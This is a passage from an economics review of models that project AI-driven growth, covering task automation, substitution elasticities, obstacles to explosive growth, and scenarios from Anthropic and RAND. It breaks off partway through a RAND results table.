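The automation rate is the weakest part of this work. If the true rate is half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' minimum lead over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. In the January 2026 version of the paper, they called ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In that version, they put the lead at 5 points or more and found that stopping automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's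 contribution to past growth at around half.

The exercise also assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly with no new uses for them, although inventors would presumably have turned to other things. On the paper's assumptions, the 87 percent therefore measures how much growth came through newly automated tasks, but it is a poor guide to how an economy without automation would have fared. It does support the narrower claim that improving machines at a fixed set of tasks brings diminishing gains.

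### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Research uses a fixed share of output, so automating production also automates research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy (λ = 1, φ = −2), and population grows by 1 percent a year. Each 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive at their tasks. It makes machines 4.1 percent more productive in one simulation, a figure that reproduces the record of private business since 1950, and 10 percent more productive in the other, which reproduces the record of the computer industry.

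| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people at the start | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Over 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2 percent growth | 13 percent higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
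| Infinite income | Only if machines eventually do every task | Before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The feedback between automation and research accelerates growth in both simulations. In the first, the doubling time of income per person falls only from 35 years to 28 over half a century. In the second, it falls to about seven years by 2040.

The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth at about twice the rate that the frontier has achieved, so its dates are based on a jump in growth six years ago. If a similar jump came in 2030, the dates would be roughly a decade later. The simulation is still useful for judging how fast growth would accelerate: even when every machine in the economy improves at the computer industry's pace, growth takes about 20 years to reach 10 percent.

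Jones presented somewhat faster versions of both scenarios in May 2026. If past patterns continue, growth rises to 2.3 percent, then 2.6 and then 3.0. In the fast case, labeled "Moore's Law everywhere" in the slides, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, a rate at which income per person doubles in under six years.

### When does the feedback overcome the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ. Like the loop gain γ in the earlier automation models, it gives the percentage by which output eventually rises when a 1 percent rise in output has worked its way through research and back into production:

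Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)]·[θl + θk·sK/(1 − sK)]

The first bracket is the effect of more research on the stock of ideas, which is one third here. In the second, θl and θk are the effects of ideas on people and machines. The factor sK/(1 − sK) accounts for the share of the economy that machines run and for the extra machines that a larger economy builds. It is about 0.57 once capital's share has settled near 36 percent. For the two simulations,

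Φ = (1/3)·(0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

Φ = (1/3)·(0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) = 2.06

These values apply when machines eventually take over almost every task, but never all of them. If Φ is below one, growth in income per person settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent, that is 19 percent a year. The economy takes a very long time to reach that rate, so growth in 2075 is still only 2.5 percent.

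The 19 percent figure deserves little weight because it is sensitive to Φ. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9 percent, and at 0.97 it would be 32 percent. Increasing returns were strong enough for an explosion in the January version of the same simulation but not in the March version. The data cannot establish whether Φ is above or below one.

If Φ is above one, growth explodes. Starting from 4.2 percent growth, the hyperbolic equation with B = Φ − 1 gives a rough estimate that income becomes infinite after 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. In the full simulation, this takes nearly 40 years because both ideas and capital have to accumulate as the weak links gradually disappear, while the equation tracks only one changing quantity.

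The elasticity of substitution enters through a second expression for Φ, which uses numbers one can observe:

Φ ≈ [l + x/(1 − σ)] / (growth of total output)

For private business, this is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or roughly one. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would be 1.3, enough for an explosion. If σ were 0.1, it would be 0.8, and growth would settle at about 4 percent a year.

### All tasks, almost all, or all but 3 percent

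Historical data show how suitable machines have been for the tasks they have already taken over, but reveal little about the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti therefore ran each simulation with three different endings.

| Tasks that machines eventually do | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, by some date | Rises to 100 percent | Explodes |
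| Almost all, with the human share shrinking towards zero | Stays at roughly its current level | 19 percent a year if past patterns continue; explodes if machines improve like computers |
| All but 3 percent | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5 percent a year |

When machines do everything, the economy becomes the fully automated one described earlier. But if people must always do 3 percent of tasks, machines eventually become so productive that only human work is scarce. In this final stage of Baumol's cost disease, output grows only as fast as people get better at their tasks, and workers receive nearly all income.

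If past patterns continue, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, because they differ only in what happens to the last few tasks. In 2023, people still did 19 percent of tasks. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remainder each year, that share would take about 109 years to fall to 3 percent. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, it would take about 46. Automation speeds up in the simulations, which shortens both times, but for decades people still couldn't tell whether growth would eventually explode or fade.

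If the last 3 percent of tasks were permanent weak links, the model's equations imply a ceiling on income per person of about 18 times its 2023 level. The economy would reach that ceiling if the whole workforce moved to those tasks and machines became infinitely productive at everything else. Income could therefore double four times before growth fades. Growth could be very fast during that period, depending on how quickly the economy automates the other tasks.

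### Is the elasticity really 0.3?

Nobody has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. A 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues puts the average at 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ because they include two ways firms can respond to higher wages, cutting back on labour-intensive tasks and giving more tasks to machines, while σ covers only the first.

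Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If tasks were good substitutes, firms would have shifted their spending towards whatever computers do well, and computers' share of income would have grown. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the technology boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence of a low elasticity for the work that computers already did. It is weaker evidence about AI that takes over new kinds of work, because moving tasks from people to machines raises the machines' share of income even when the elasticity is low.

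The elasticity estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, while the formula for infinite productivity applies them to an unlimited change. The elasticity may not stay the same that far outside experience. People usually find more ways around a shortage when they have longer to adjust, so the elasticity might be higher over decades than over a few years. If cognitive work is a third of the economy, the gain from making it infinitely productive is 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and 238 percent with an elasticity of 0.75.

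*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* sets σ to one in its main analysis, which makes labour's share of costs equal to the share of tasks that people do. This assumption simplifies the analysis but is not evidence that σ is one. On present evidence, σ is much more likely to be below one. An estimate of 0.3 is reasonable but could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

However, even with a low elasticity, weak links limit growth only while people still do those tasks. In the data-driven model of Farboodi and colleagues, automation spreads quickly enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, so capital's share of income rises even when σ is below one.

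### Do past automation speeds apply to general AI?

The historical automation rate comes from machines built for particular jobs, such as combine harvesters and welding robots. An AI system that can learn most jobs might take over the remaining tasks much faster. The blogger at Bayesian Investor makes this objection to Jones's fast scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by then. The blogger notes that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI, and that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been rising rapidly in METR's tests.

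In the model, income per person grows by about l + x/(1 − σ) a year when labour's share of income is stable, where x is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. If σ is 0.3 and l is 0.5 percent, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 21 percent of those tasks every year, so the number left to people would halve roughly every three and a half years. This rate of automation is 12 times the historical rate for private business and five times the rate in the computer industry.

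Much of the disagreement is about robots. Jones and Tonetti list work that they expect people to do for at least several decades:

- helping a patient with dementia through a confused night,
- rewiring a renovated building,
- running a kindergarten classroom,
- negotiating a delicate business deal,
- playing professional sport.

Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever hard-to-automate tasks the economy needs to grow. Bayesian Investor thinks robot software now learns well enough and the main obstacle left is ordinary hardware engineering. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy, and the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks would no longer matter.

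Jones's slides give two reasons for caution. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, but more than 20 years later they are still spreading slowly. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Both examples involve systems built for one purpose, so they are weaker evidence about AI that can learn a whole job than about how many tasks can remain once a system does the central one well. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) adds that most of the evidence on cost savings from AI comes from tasks that are relatively easy for it.

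The past automation rate is a poor upper limit, as the objection says, because no single technology has ever been able to learn so much of human work. But the objection replaces a measured rate with a forecast about robots. To predict growth above 30 percent, one must assume that this forecast holds for nearly all physical work, not just for the work that AI already does on a computer.

### Would economies reorganise around bottlenecks?

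If one task holds back the whole economy, anyone who can speed it up stands to earn a great deal, so bottlenecks attract effort. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this response. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task by the same percentage, so researchers can't choose to work on the tasks that matter most.

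Economies have always rewarded inventors for automating bottlenecks. The automation rate measured between 1950 and 2023 therefore includes their efforts, and US growth stayed near 2 percent. The model also includes one form of adjustment, in which wages rise as machines improve at other tasks, and machines that were once too expensive for a task become worth using. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, argues that bottlenecks could make automation benefit workers. The same high wages would increase the reward for automating their jobs.

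AI could still make the response stronger than it used to be. Training a human researcher for a new field takes years, whereas a company could move a large AI workforce to a new problem almost at once. The model can't represent this or AI that improves itself, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey also suggests that AI might raise λ and φ by helping researchers search and combine earlier work. With λ at 1, raising φ from −2 to −1 would lift the first bracket of Φ from one third to one half. Φ for private business would then rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, turning slow acceleration into an eventual explosion.

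Coey proposes adding digital workers as a separate input, but they already count as machines in the model, since machines can completely replace people at a task. Counting them separately speeds up growth only if companies can multiply them faster than other capital or if they can do the tasks that are holding the economy back. If the economy is short of electricians, for example, digital workers would help little.

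AI may also help people do bottleneck tasks without replacing them. The model assumes that machines don't help a person with a task the person is doing, but an electrician with an AI assistant might find faults faster. This matters most if some work always needs people, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people get better at that work. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year, partly by introspection. If better tools raised it to 3 percent, the economy would grow faster than the US does today even if some tasks were never automated, and income per person would double every 23 years.

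## What else could keep GDP from doubling quickly?

Even if machines could do every job, other obstacles might stop GDP from doubling every few years. Slow adoption, weak demand and most regulation would delay fast growth. The time needed to build factories and robots would limit its speed. Shortages of land and energy would end it, though only after several doublings. Strict, lasting worldwide regulation could prevent it altogether, as could a preference for leisure or human services over anything machines can make.

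Economists weighing much the same obstacles reach different conclusions. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to growth of 30 percent a year and judged each unlikely to block it. Moll and Imas argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at the same time. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years.

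### Slow adoption

An AI system that can do a job adds nothing to GDP until firms use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Earlier technologies spread slowly. Electrification in Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950, but Davidson calculates that it would have taken seven years in a world growing ten times as fast.

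Erdil and Besiroglu find slow automation more compelling than most other objections. Some tasks, especially physical ones, may need far more computing power and data than others, so decades could pass between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. If full automation multiplied GWP by 10,000 over 80 years, growth would average 12 percent a year. That is well below their threshold, although GWP would still double every six years. The average would be 26 percent over 40 years and 36 percent over 30. They think 30 to 40 years is the longest the transition could plausibly take.

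They also argue that the largest gains from automation would come last. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines do their tasks at almost no cost. Output is then proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks left to people. Automating 1 percent of all tasks raises output by 2 percent at the start, by 23 percent when it cuts the human share from 10 to 9 percent, and by 56 percent when it cuts that share from 5 to 4 percent. A steady pace of automation would therefore bring slow growth followed by very fast growth.

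However, automation has slowed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business, machines took over less than half as many tasks a year after 2000 as between 1950 and 1975. If automation keeps slowing, the late surge never comes, so the argument works only if general-purpose AI ends the slowdown.

### Regulation and resistance

Governments could restrict the largest training runs, ban unsupervised AI from hospitals and courts, or stop companies from training on copyrighted material. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last when the gains from breaking them are so large. Better algorithms also keep making training cheaper, so regulators would have to watch ever smaller projects. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. As a precedent, they point to England's ban on exporting machinery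 and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded it from the 1780s until its repeal in the 1840s.

The precedent shows how hard it is for one country to keep a technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about domestic rules on using a technology, which often have strong local support. In a 2021 review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones expects pilots, doctors, unionised government workers and the owners of old equipment to resist changes that would make their skills or assets worthless. He adds that most people already live in countries that fail to use existing technology, where consumption is at most a fifth of the level at the frontier.

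Davidson replied to Jones that one permissive region would be enough, because others would copy it or it would come to dominate GWP. That could still take years. If the region starts with 5 percent of GWP and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent, world growth is only 4.4 percent at first. The region needs nearly 13 years to reach half of GWP, when world growth is 16.5 percent. It also has to keep buying chips and minerals from countries that may disapprove. Regulation in most places would therefore delay an explosion, but preventing one would take a lasting agreement among all the countries that could host it.

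### The time needed to build factories and robots

Suppose machines do all the work, so that Y = A·K, but new machines start work only τ years after people pay for them. If the economy grows at a continuous rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−g·τ) when it ordered the machines that are arriving now. Ignoring wear and tear, growth is therefore

g = s·A·e^(−g·τ)

where s is the saving rate. An economy that would grow by 30 percent a year without any delay grows by 20 percent with a delay of two years, 14.5 percent with five and 10.5 percent with ten. Its doubling time rises from 2.3 years to 3.5, 4.8 and 6.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu call the effect of such delays minor in their own model, but in this one a two-year delay removes a third of growth. Even so, building time never stops growth or forces it back to 3 percent.

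*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly an economy could double, using US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It finds a doubling time of about a year, assuming full automation, no other improvement in technology, and production concentrated in the industries that matter most for making more machines. In a comment under the post, its author argues that chip factories need not slow this growth, because they are a small part of the equipment required and the economy could offset their long lead times by building more of them.

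This is the best reply to the objection, but it gives a maximum speed for an economy designed to grow, and today's economy would first have to become one. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) similarly argues that analyses by the researcher Damon Binder show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The fastest real example, China's catch-up growth, peaked at about 15 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that rate, though frontier economies would have no existing technology to copy.

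Benjamin Jones argues that growth of 30 percent would require entirely new kinds of equipment. The move from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and pilots, and left little work for stables and coach drivers. More of the same machines may not help. Self-driving cars save the cost of a driver, but more of them don't get passengers to their destination sooner, and may cause congestion. Faster travel requires inventions, and inventions require experiments. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for it to be built.

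Davidson answered that much growth needs little new infrastructure. AI could provide expert medical, legal and teaching services over existing networks. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average, and bringing everyone to that level in 18 years would mean growth of about 30 percent a year. Jones objected that Baumol's cost disease would shrink these services' share of GDP. He added that poor countries lag for reasons such as corruption and conflict, which AI wouldn't obviously fix. He found a decade of 30 percent growth more plausible than a longer period.

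### Land, energy and physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu put built-up land at about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed land in fixed proportion, GWP could grow 67-fold, or about six doublings, before all of it was built up, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year. Energy would allow growth for longer. They put human energy use at roughly a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth in one passage and a ten-thousandth in another, which would allow 26 or 35 years of growth at the same rate.

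Raw materials could run short sooner if the economy grew faster. At 3.5 percent a year, gross world product grows about thirtyfold in a century. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce that much. At 30 percent a year, the economy would reach that size in 13 years. For growth to continue, people would have to find substitutes or get more value from each tonne of material about eight times as fast as they would at 3.5 percent.

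Electricity supply could limit growth long before the available sunlight does, because power stations and grids also take time to build. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, warns that the electricity demand of data centres could raise energy prices, inflation and interest rates.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, but one bottleneck, slower population growth, then stopped the acceleration. From this history, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower, because returns to capital and labour together appear to be well above the level their model needs for acceleration. The rule relies on a single past event, so it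 can't give a precise estimate.

The laws of physics are a more distant limit and don't prevent the next several doublings of GDP. By one estimate, computers on Earth could in principle run 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million for every person alive.

### Weak demand and investment

Workers who lose their jobs to machines also lose the income they spend. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that a mass-market economy must eventually decline if automation goes far enough, because its workers are also its customers. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outpace consumption and profits would collapse.

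Weak demand is more likely to cause a slump or a delay than to prevent fast growth permanently. New machines count as output, so GDP can grow quickly even when most of it is investment. Governments can also give people money to spend, and central banks can cut interest rates.

AI is currently adding to demand. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. The US economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which discourages investment in housing. The Korea Times piece predicts that the boom will end in a crash that would damage savings and confidence.

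Investment could also falter if inventions become obsolete before their developers can profit from them. On the podcast Epoch After Hours, Trammell says AI language models may be an example, since rivals quickly overtake each new system. Companies have kept investing anyway. If they stopped, governments could fund the research, so this obstacle would probably slow innovation without ending it.

### Leisure and human services

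People might take some of the gains from technology as free time. Working hours in rich countries have already fallen as wages have risen. If every doubling of productivity led people to work 10 percent fewer hours, output would grow about 85 percent as fast as productivity. If they cut their hours as fast as productivity rose, output wouldn't grow at all. People could more easily afford to work less if real wages rose by 10 percent a year, because wages would then double about every seven years.

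Once machines do all the work, people can no longer slow growth by working less, but they can slow it by choosing to stop building machines. Households may eventually want no more of them. But it would not be enough for most people to stop, because those who kept reinvesting would own a growing share of the economy. Governments competing for military power might also never decide that they had enough machines.

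A lasting preference for services provided by humans would limit growth in a different way, because more machines can't satisfy it. People still watch human chess players, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise if only humans could do some tasks, displaced workers moved into those tasks, and machines became infinitely productive at everything else.

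| Share of tasks that must stay human | Rise in output if the elasticity is 1/3 | Rise in output if the elasticity is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 89-fold | about 22,000-fold |
| 10 percent | 32-fold | about 2,200-fold |
| 25 percent | 8-fold | about 100-fold |

They consider human shares of 5 to 10 percent and an elasticity of 0.7 realistic. Even the most pessimistic case in the table allows three doublings, enough for eight years of 30 percent annual growth.

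The weak point is the assumption that the human share stays fixed. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn more than $17 an hour because rich customers like having them. As people get richer, they may invent more such jobs, and Baumol's cost disease would then make the acceleration fade. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that chip production, energy use and military strength could still grow explosively. This is an important point about AI's effects, but in making it they concede that GDP might not grow explosively.

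### How GDP counts goods that become cheap

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by how much people spend on it. When a good becomes very cheap, its weight usually shrinks. Benjamin Jones gives farming as an example. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester, but agriculture's share of US GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of percent.

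Measured GDP growth depends on which year's prices are used to value output. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on a good whose relative price then halves ten times. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they buy 32 times as much of it if they buy the same amount of everything else. GDP then roughly quadruples when valued at the old prices, but grows by only about 0.3 percent when valued at the new ones.

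| Prices used to value output | Measured rise in real GDP |
|---|---|
| Prices before the fall | 310 percent |
| Prices updated continually | 11 percent |
| Prices after the fall | 0.3 percent |

Many statistical agencies use a method close to the one in the middle row, linking short comparisons based on recent prices. The small result may be accurate. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if people's preferences follow the same constant-elasticity formula, GDP measured this way rises exactly in line with their satisfaction. The 32nd unit of a cheap good adds little to GDP because it adds little to their satisfaction.

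Welfare could rise much faster than GDP because GDP misses some gains from automation. If a free AI system gives better medical advice than a paid doctor, patients benefit but GDP no longer includes the doctor's fee. If a clinic uses AI to make better diagnoses at the same price, statisticians may record no improvement. GDP also leaves out the value of free time and longer lives.

Erdil and Besiroglu think GDP statistics would still show explosive growth. One study they cite finds that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They also note that later revisions to GDP figures show no consistent bias. The revisions are weak evidence, because a revised figure can omit the same benefits as the original. But only enormous omissions could hide explosive growth. If statisticians missed a quarter of all growth, a true rate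 of 30 percent would still appear as more than 22 percent.

### Do the obstacles add up?

The table shows whether Erdil and Besiroglu think each objection would block explosive growth. The last column sorts the obstacles by their main effect. Weak demand and leisure were not among the nine objections they assessed.

| Obstacle | Verdict | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Delays growth |
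| Regulation | Unlikely | Delays growth, or prevents it if strict, worldwide and lasting |
| AI too unreliable to use without supervision | Unlikely | Delays growth until developers solve the problem |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Building time caps speed; land and energy eventually end growth |
| Flawed statistics | Unlikely | Hides growth |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Caps speed |
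| Preference for human services | Very unlikely | Prevents lasting fast growth |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | End growth after many doublings |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | None; a reason for initial doubt |
| Weak demand | – | Delays growth |
| Preference for leisure | – | Caps speed, or prevents growth if strong enough |

Even if each of the nine obstacles is unlikely to block explosive growth, the chance that at least one does can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means a 15 percent chance of blocking it and "very unlikely" means 5 percent. If the obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be 36 percent. If they were as closely linked as possible, that chance would be 85 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu believe the obstacles are linked, since very capable AI would help people get around many bottlenecks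 at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. They call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low but warn against high confidence that it will happen.

Their case depends heavily on growth models. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* warns that a model's simplifications become less trustworthy the further conditions move from those it was designed to explain. This is a good reason to distrust a precise probability, including a very low one.

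Moll and Imas accept that standard models can produce explosive growth, but list five assumptions behind that result:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of moving to messy jobs, human services or scarce physical goods.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyberattacks destroy large amounts of economic value.
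5. AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The five conditions aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities could give an answer that is too low or too high. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, multiplying would give a 33 percent chance that all five hold. Some conditions make others more likely, which would make that figure too low. Automated research would help engineers automate other work, which links the first and fifth, and wider automation would leave fewer other things to spend money on, which links the first and second. Other connections would make the figure too high. Faster automation would put more people out of work at once, which could reduce demand, and more capable AI could carry out worse cyberattacks, although it could also improve defences.

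Not all five assumptions are strictly necessary, though the first two are the hardest to do without. In the Y = A·K model, output can grow by 30 percent a year without technological progress if machines are productive enough. A cyberattack that destroyed 5 percent of output would set back an economy growing that fast by only about two months.

Moll and Imas also suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, which would make people a hundred times as rich after 30 years. Benjamin Jones likewise finds sustained growth of 30 percent hard to imagine, because it would multiply income by about 700 in 25 years. Davidson replied that growth of 3 percent would have sounded just as absurd to an economist in 1600. These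 calculations make clear how much growth is being claimed, but people's sense of what is absurd is a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

The two assessments cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Moll and Imas discuss the next 10 to 15 years and explicitly make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss the whole century and assume that AI able to do nearly all work arrives. A delay of 20 years would be enough for both to be right. Even the baseline growth rate of 4 to 5 percent a year would double income in 14 to 18 years, about half the time it has taken at the frontier since 1900.

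## What growth rates do calibrated models give, and do the data show acceleration?

Calibrated models give growth rates from about 2 percent a year, which doubles an economy in 35 years, to more than 30 percent, which doubles it in under three. The models differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI does, how soon firms use it, and how fast the economy can add computers and other capital. By late 2026 the United States was investing heavily in AI, and its productivity was growing faster than in the 2010s, but neither output nor productivity showed the acceleration that the high-growth models describe.

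### Adding up cost savings

The smallest estimates come from Hulten's theorem, which covers small improvements in an efficient economy. If firms cut the cost of an activity, TFP rises by the percentage saving times that activity's share of GDP. Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI, and a growing literature has followed. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, write the formula as

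TFP gain ≈ s·m·d·a

- **s** is labour's share of income, which they set at 0.6.
- **m** is the share of human tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect.
- **d** is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- **a** is the saving each time they use it, in logarithms. A value of 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36 percent.

If AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and the saving is 0.45, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

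This formula can't produce an explosion, because it has no feedback from higher output to better AI or more machines. Even if AI did every human task at half the cost, the gain would be about 0.42, which is large but happens only once.

Acemoglu estimates a gain of less than 2 percent of US GDP over ten years, or 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of growth a year. Added to growth of 2 percent, that would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 32 or 33. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put more optimistic inputs into the same formula and got a larger effect, so better measurements of what AI can do and how firms use it could narrow the disagreement. Korinek and colleagues place their result in the same broad range as 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies, which were about 1.5 points a year. If growth rose from 2 to 3.5 percent and stayed there, GDP would double in about 20 years.

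### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They model the US economy to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions and don't assign probabilities to them. In the model, AI can do only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Without AI, the model's GDP would grow by 2 percent a year.

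| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Saving per use, in logs (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7 percent | 3.1 percent | 13.4 percent |
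| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Doubling time at that rate | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |

The growth rates in the table are continuous. In annual terms, the extreme case is growth of 16.6 percent.

The productivity gain is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one because the differences in three inputs multiply. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it for three times as large a share of them, and each use saves 2.7 times as much. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.007 for the modest scenario and 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144 for the extreme one. Two economists who disagree by a factor of two or three about each input could therefore reach very different estimates of the gain.

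GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest in the machines that automated work needs. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The result depends heavily on how easily the economy can add this capital. Korinek and colleagues measure this with the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent. They use an elasticity of 3 and also report results for three other values.

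| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Extra capital, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 percent | 21.3 percent | 33.5 percent |
| 3 (main case) | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent | 56.3 percent |
| 6 | 9.1 percent | 37.2 percent | 67.1 percent |
| Unlimited supply at a fixed price | 10.0 percent | 43.3 percent | 82.2 percent |

The GDP gain in the extreme scenario doubles between the top and bottom rows, although the AI is the same in both. If the extra growth in 2030 changed in proportion to the logarithm of the GDP gain, total growth would range from about 11 to 19 percent, and the doubling time from about six years to three and a half. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that an elasticity of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computers, which companies can finance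 on world markets and build in a year or two. This argument is reasonable for computers but weaker for power stations.

The 15 percent growth rate is also temporary, because AI raises the level of output and so speeds up growth only while it is spreading. The model leaves out most of the feedback that could sustain faster growth. Research funding follows a fixed path as a share of GDP, so a larger economy does more research, but new ideas don't make AI better at automating tasks. The model therefore can't produce a singularity. Even the extreme scenario raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. They stop at 2030 mainly because the model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

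Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for its extreme scenario and lists objections from the economists who reviewed a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The scenarios are useful for working out what a belief about AI implies for GDP, but they aren't evidence about which belief is correct.

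### RAND's simulations to 2045

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, adds more of the missing feedback and compares two extremes over the next 20 years. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers completely, and companies can add more of these systems by buying more computers. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges.

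| Scenario, 2025–2045 | Average annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8 percent | 39 years |
| Tool World | 2.0 percent | 35 years |
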